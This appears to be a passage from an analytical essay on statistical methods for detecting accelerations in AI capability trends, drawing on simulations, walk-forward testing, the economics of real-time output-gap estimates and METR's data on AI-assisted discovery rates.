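The obvious remedy is to start a new baseline once the change is confirmed, but smaller changes take longer to confirm. In November 2026, the upper edge of Epoch AI's range for the next record was 6 points above its trend line. If the trend of 14 points a year suddenly doubled, the frontier would cross that edge in about five months. If the trend sped up by 20%, the frontier would gain only 2.8 extra points a year and take more than two years to cross it. An analyst who refitted the line every year would have raised the baseline before then.

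### A simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues used artificial data to measure how long it takes to detect an acceleration in capability. They generated models with random release dates over a period such as 2020 to 2030. The models' true capability rose linearly until a chosen date, then 2, 4 or 8 times as fast, with some random noise. The difficulty of the artificial benchmarks kept rising at the original pace.

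Ho and colleagues tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores within set bounds, such as 5% to 95%. The detection rule had to estimate the models' true capabilities from these scores before comparing slopes, as an analyst would with real models.

With moderate noise, the rule detected a doubling within two to three months when every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

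This speed came with many false alarms. On data with no acceleration, the rule detected acceleration between 14% and 54% of the time, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window, with an average of 38%. Suppose that progress doubles in 10 of the 100 periods an analyst checks, and that the rule detects all 10. At the average rate, it would also raise about 34 false alarms, so only 23% of its alarms would be real. That share would be 44% at the lowest false-alarm rate and 17% at the highest.

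On real data, the rule was slower to flag an acceleration. Ho and colleagues found a slope ratio of 1.95 with a break in April 2024, just under their limit of 2. Including models from before 2023 lowered the ratio to 1.7. So in late 2025, more than a year and a half after the break, the rule still had not flagged an acceleration, although Epoch AI described it as clear in April 2026. More data might not have helped, because if the true ratio is 1.9, a rule with a limit of 2 should not flag an acceleration however long the analyst waits.

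Anthropic's later acceleration also took longer to establish than the simulation suggests. METR dates its start to October 2025. In spring 2026, after Mythos Preview, Todd still thought it was "too early to tell" whether progress had sped up. METR published its estimate only in November.

### Walk-forward testing

An analyst can test how late a rule would have raised an alarm by running it on past data. In walk-forward testing, the analyst picks an old date, hides all later data, fits the baseline and records whether the rule raises an alarm. They then move the date forward and repeat. By comparing the dated alarms with what happened next, they can identify delays, misses and false alarms.

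Epoch AI used this procedure to compare its eight curves, but measured forecast errors instead of alarms. It checked several horizons, from the next model to 12 months ahead. It had chosen six months as the main horizon beforehand, so it could not pick whichever horizon favored a particular curve.

Hiding later models doesn't fully recreate what was known at an earlier date, because their results also change the scores of older models. Epoch AI took its ECI scores from a single version of the index, which already included later results. Anthropic came closer to the conditions at the time by refitting its whole index as of each past release date.

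Revisions to the data can change whether the frontier falls above or below a baseline. In Epoch AI's data for models up to December 2025, the frontier was 154.0, or 4.0 points above GPT-5. In the September 2026 data, the frontier on December 11, 2025 was 155.1, mainly because of the addition of GPT-5.2 Pro. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5 predicts a gain of 4.8 points by that date, so the frontier was 0.8 points below the line in the older data and 0.2 above it in the newer. Both gaps are too small to matter, but the sign changed, and a walk-forward test on the newer data would produce a verdict that nobody could have reached at the time.

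### The output gap in real time

Revisions to a baseline can be large, as they are for the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and its trend. Policymakers use the gap to judge whether the economy needs support or restraint, so they need an estimate for the latest quarter, where the trend is hardest to estimate. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that later revisions to estimates of the US gap were about as large as the gap itself.

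In their 2001 working paper, they estimated the trend in eight ways for each quarter from 1966 to 1997, using the data available at the time. They compared these real-time estimates with final estimates made from data published in early 2000. To separate the causes of the revisions, they also made estimates that used the 2000 data but ignored everything after the quarter in question. These differ from the real-time estimates only because statisticians had revised the data. The rest of the revision comes from adding data for later quarters.

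The table shows four of the eight methods. It gives the gap's standard deviation and the revisions' root mean squares, all in percentage points, so the two causes don't add up to the total.

| Trend | Size of final gap | Total revision | From revised data | From later quarters | Wrong sign in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 49% |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 22% |
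| Quadratic curve | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 35% |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter, a smooth curve | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 41% |

In all four rows, adding later quarters changed the estimates more than revising the data did. The straight line did worst because it assumed a constant growth rate, while US growth had slowed after 1973. Even refitted every quarter, the line gave real-time estimates that were too low by 4.8 points on average. Allowing for a break in the trend at the slowdown brought the average error close to zero. But Orphanides and van Norden included the break only from 1977, because an economist could not reasonably have added it earlier. The baseline therefore took about three years to reflect a change of slope that looks obvious in hindsight.

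Waiting another quarter would not have helped much because the errors persisted, with a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.96 between one quarter's revision and the next. Adding inflation as a second indicator did not make the estimates more reliable either, since the larger models had more parameters to estimate. For the same reason, adding more indicators may not fix a divergence alarm.

An alarm about a new AI model also depends on the trend at the end of the sample, where no later observations can correct it. The problem may be worse for AI, because Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is based on 13 records from less than two years.

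The comparison is too pessimistic in other respects. An output gap is usually a few percent of output, while AI analysts are often looking for a doubling of the pace, which can stand out even against a poorly estimated trend. Economists also expect output to return to its trend, but AI capability has no such tendency, so a real departure should keep growing until it is hard to miss. Analysts can also give new tests to old models that are still available, while economists cannot rerun the economy of 1975.

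*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues that a poor central estimate can still be useful if its error range is accurate. But it is difficult to get an accurate range that is also narrow enough to use. Orphanides and van Norden tested the ranges from four models. Two understated the uncertainty, and in the worse case the typical revision was 3 times the stated standard error. The other two gave ranges consistent with the revisions, but those ranges included zero in nearly every quarter for 32 years, so an alarm based on them would almost never have sounded, even though there were several recessions in that period.

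Even "final" estimates keep changing. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* revisits a finding that the Federal Reserve's real-time estimates had become more reliable since the mid-1990s. Much of that improvement disappears once the final series includes revisions made after the global financial crisis. An analyst who reassesses an old AI alarm should therefore date the new assessment too, because later revisions may change it.

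### Discovery rates before and after January 2026

Some questions need a baseline from before AI had much effect, because refitting it to later data would build that effect into the expected value. METR's *Q* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examines how much AI has sped up discovery. It plots public records of software vulnerabilities, solved mathematics problems and faster algorithms, and marks January 2026 as the date from which AI's effect might show.

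Reports of vulnerabilities rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by August 5, 2026. Microsoft's rate was about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. An alarm set at twice the 2025 rate would flag both, but it would be hard to interpret because people may have found more flaws by spending more money on the search. By one company's count, known cases of attackers exploiting a flaw also rose only 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while reported vulnerabilities rose 45%.

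A constantly updated baseline could miss the recent growth in combinatorics papers. Researchers posted 377 to the main mathematics preprint server in January 2026 and 743 in July, an average increase of about 12% a month. An alarm set at 30% above the previous month would probably not have gone off, even though July's total was double the 2025 average of 368 papers a month. METR warns that this counts papers and not discoveries.

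Counting solved problems is a more direct measure, but the numbers are small. The mathematician Ben Green maintains a list of 100 open problems, 13 of which mathematicians resolved between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, just over one more would have been resolved between January and mid-August 2026. METR reports progress on three in that period, one of them only half solved. If solutions arrive at random at the old rate, about 11% of such periods would have three or more, so this is weak evidence of acceleration. METR reached the same view of the five well-known lists it examined, from which AI had by then helped solve three problems in 2026.

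The mathematician Paul Erdős left a longer list, with hundreds of open questions. Solutions to them have clearly become more frequent, but METR could not construct a reliable record of when earlier solutions appeared. Its rough version shows an unexplained rise in 2024 as well as one in 2026, so starting the baseline in 2024 gives a smaller jump than starting it earlier.

None of the seven series on algorithms showed a clear change of slope. The chess engine Stockfish has one of the better baselines, because testers have played each version against a fixed opponent on the same hardware. It has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. METR found this lack of change puzzling, given recent announcements of AI-driven optimization, and suggested that AI companies may be keeping their best results private.

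The choice of January 2026 is also a judgment. If AI had already raised the rate of discovery in 2025, a baseline that includes that year is too high, and comparisons with it would understate AI's effect. Anthropic's policy threshold, as Cotra describes it, has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide when AI began to contribute much to research.

### Practices and their costs

Analysts should keep dated versions of their baselines and the data behind them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists versions 1.0 and 1.1 separately and links to the code and raw data. Without these records, analysts can easily compare numbers from different scales by mistake. In the AECI scores published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Anthropic corrected the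 error nine days later in the system card for Opus 4.7.

That error may affect the conclusion about Anthropic's acceleration. The version of Sonnet that Anthropic used by mistake scores about 4 points higher than the original on the public index. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake stretched every gap between scores. The slope of 28.8 points a year after Opus 4.5 comes from the stretched scale, while the baseline of 13.6 comes from the corrected one, so the earlier ratio of 2.1 mixes two scales. If the mistake explains the whole difference between the earlier baseline of 15.5 and the later one of 13.6, the slope becomes 25.3 on the corrected scale and the ratio falls to 1.9. A drawback of keeping several versions is that readers may quote whichever official number they prefer.

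The analyst should publish the limit and the method for calculating the residual before the results arrive. Otherwise it is too easy to choose a limit that produces the desired answer. The analyst should also publish the rule's false-alarm rate, from simulations or walk-forward tests, and say which results are too close to call, such as Ho and colleagues' ratio of 1.95 when the limit is 2. The drawback is that a realistic error band may be so wide that the rule detects a change long after it happens, and narrowing the band to detect changes sooner brings back the false alarms.

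A fixed baseline and an updated one work better together than either alone. After a confirmed change, the fixed baseline measures the total departure, while the updated one can detect the next change. If only the fixed baseline's alarm is on, the earlier change may be persisting, or progress may be speeding up too gradually to trigger the updated one. To tell these apart, the analyst can check whether the ratio to the fixed baseline is steady, say at 1.9, or still climbing, say from 1.2 to 1.4 to 1.7. Each extra baseline adds a chance of a false alarm and gives the analyst another number to choose from afterwards. Naming the main baseline in advance reduces both problems.

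Of these practices, recalculating old alarms takes the most resources. When METR (2026) revised its time-horizon tests in January, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 previously measured models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools, and some models had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates fell within the old error ranges, which is reassuring about those 14 models but isn't evidence about the other 19. Developers could make later checks easier by keeping old models available to testers, though they would have to pay for storage and chips.

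The original verdict should stay on record beside the restated one. In November, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That is evidence about whether a warning should have been raised in the summer, but whether Anthropic's judgment in August was reasonable depends on the data and baseline it had then.
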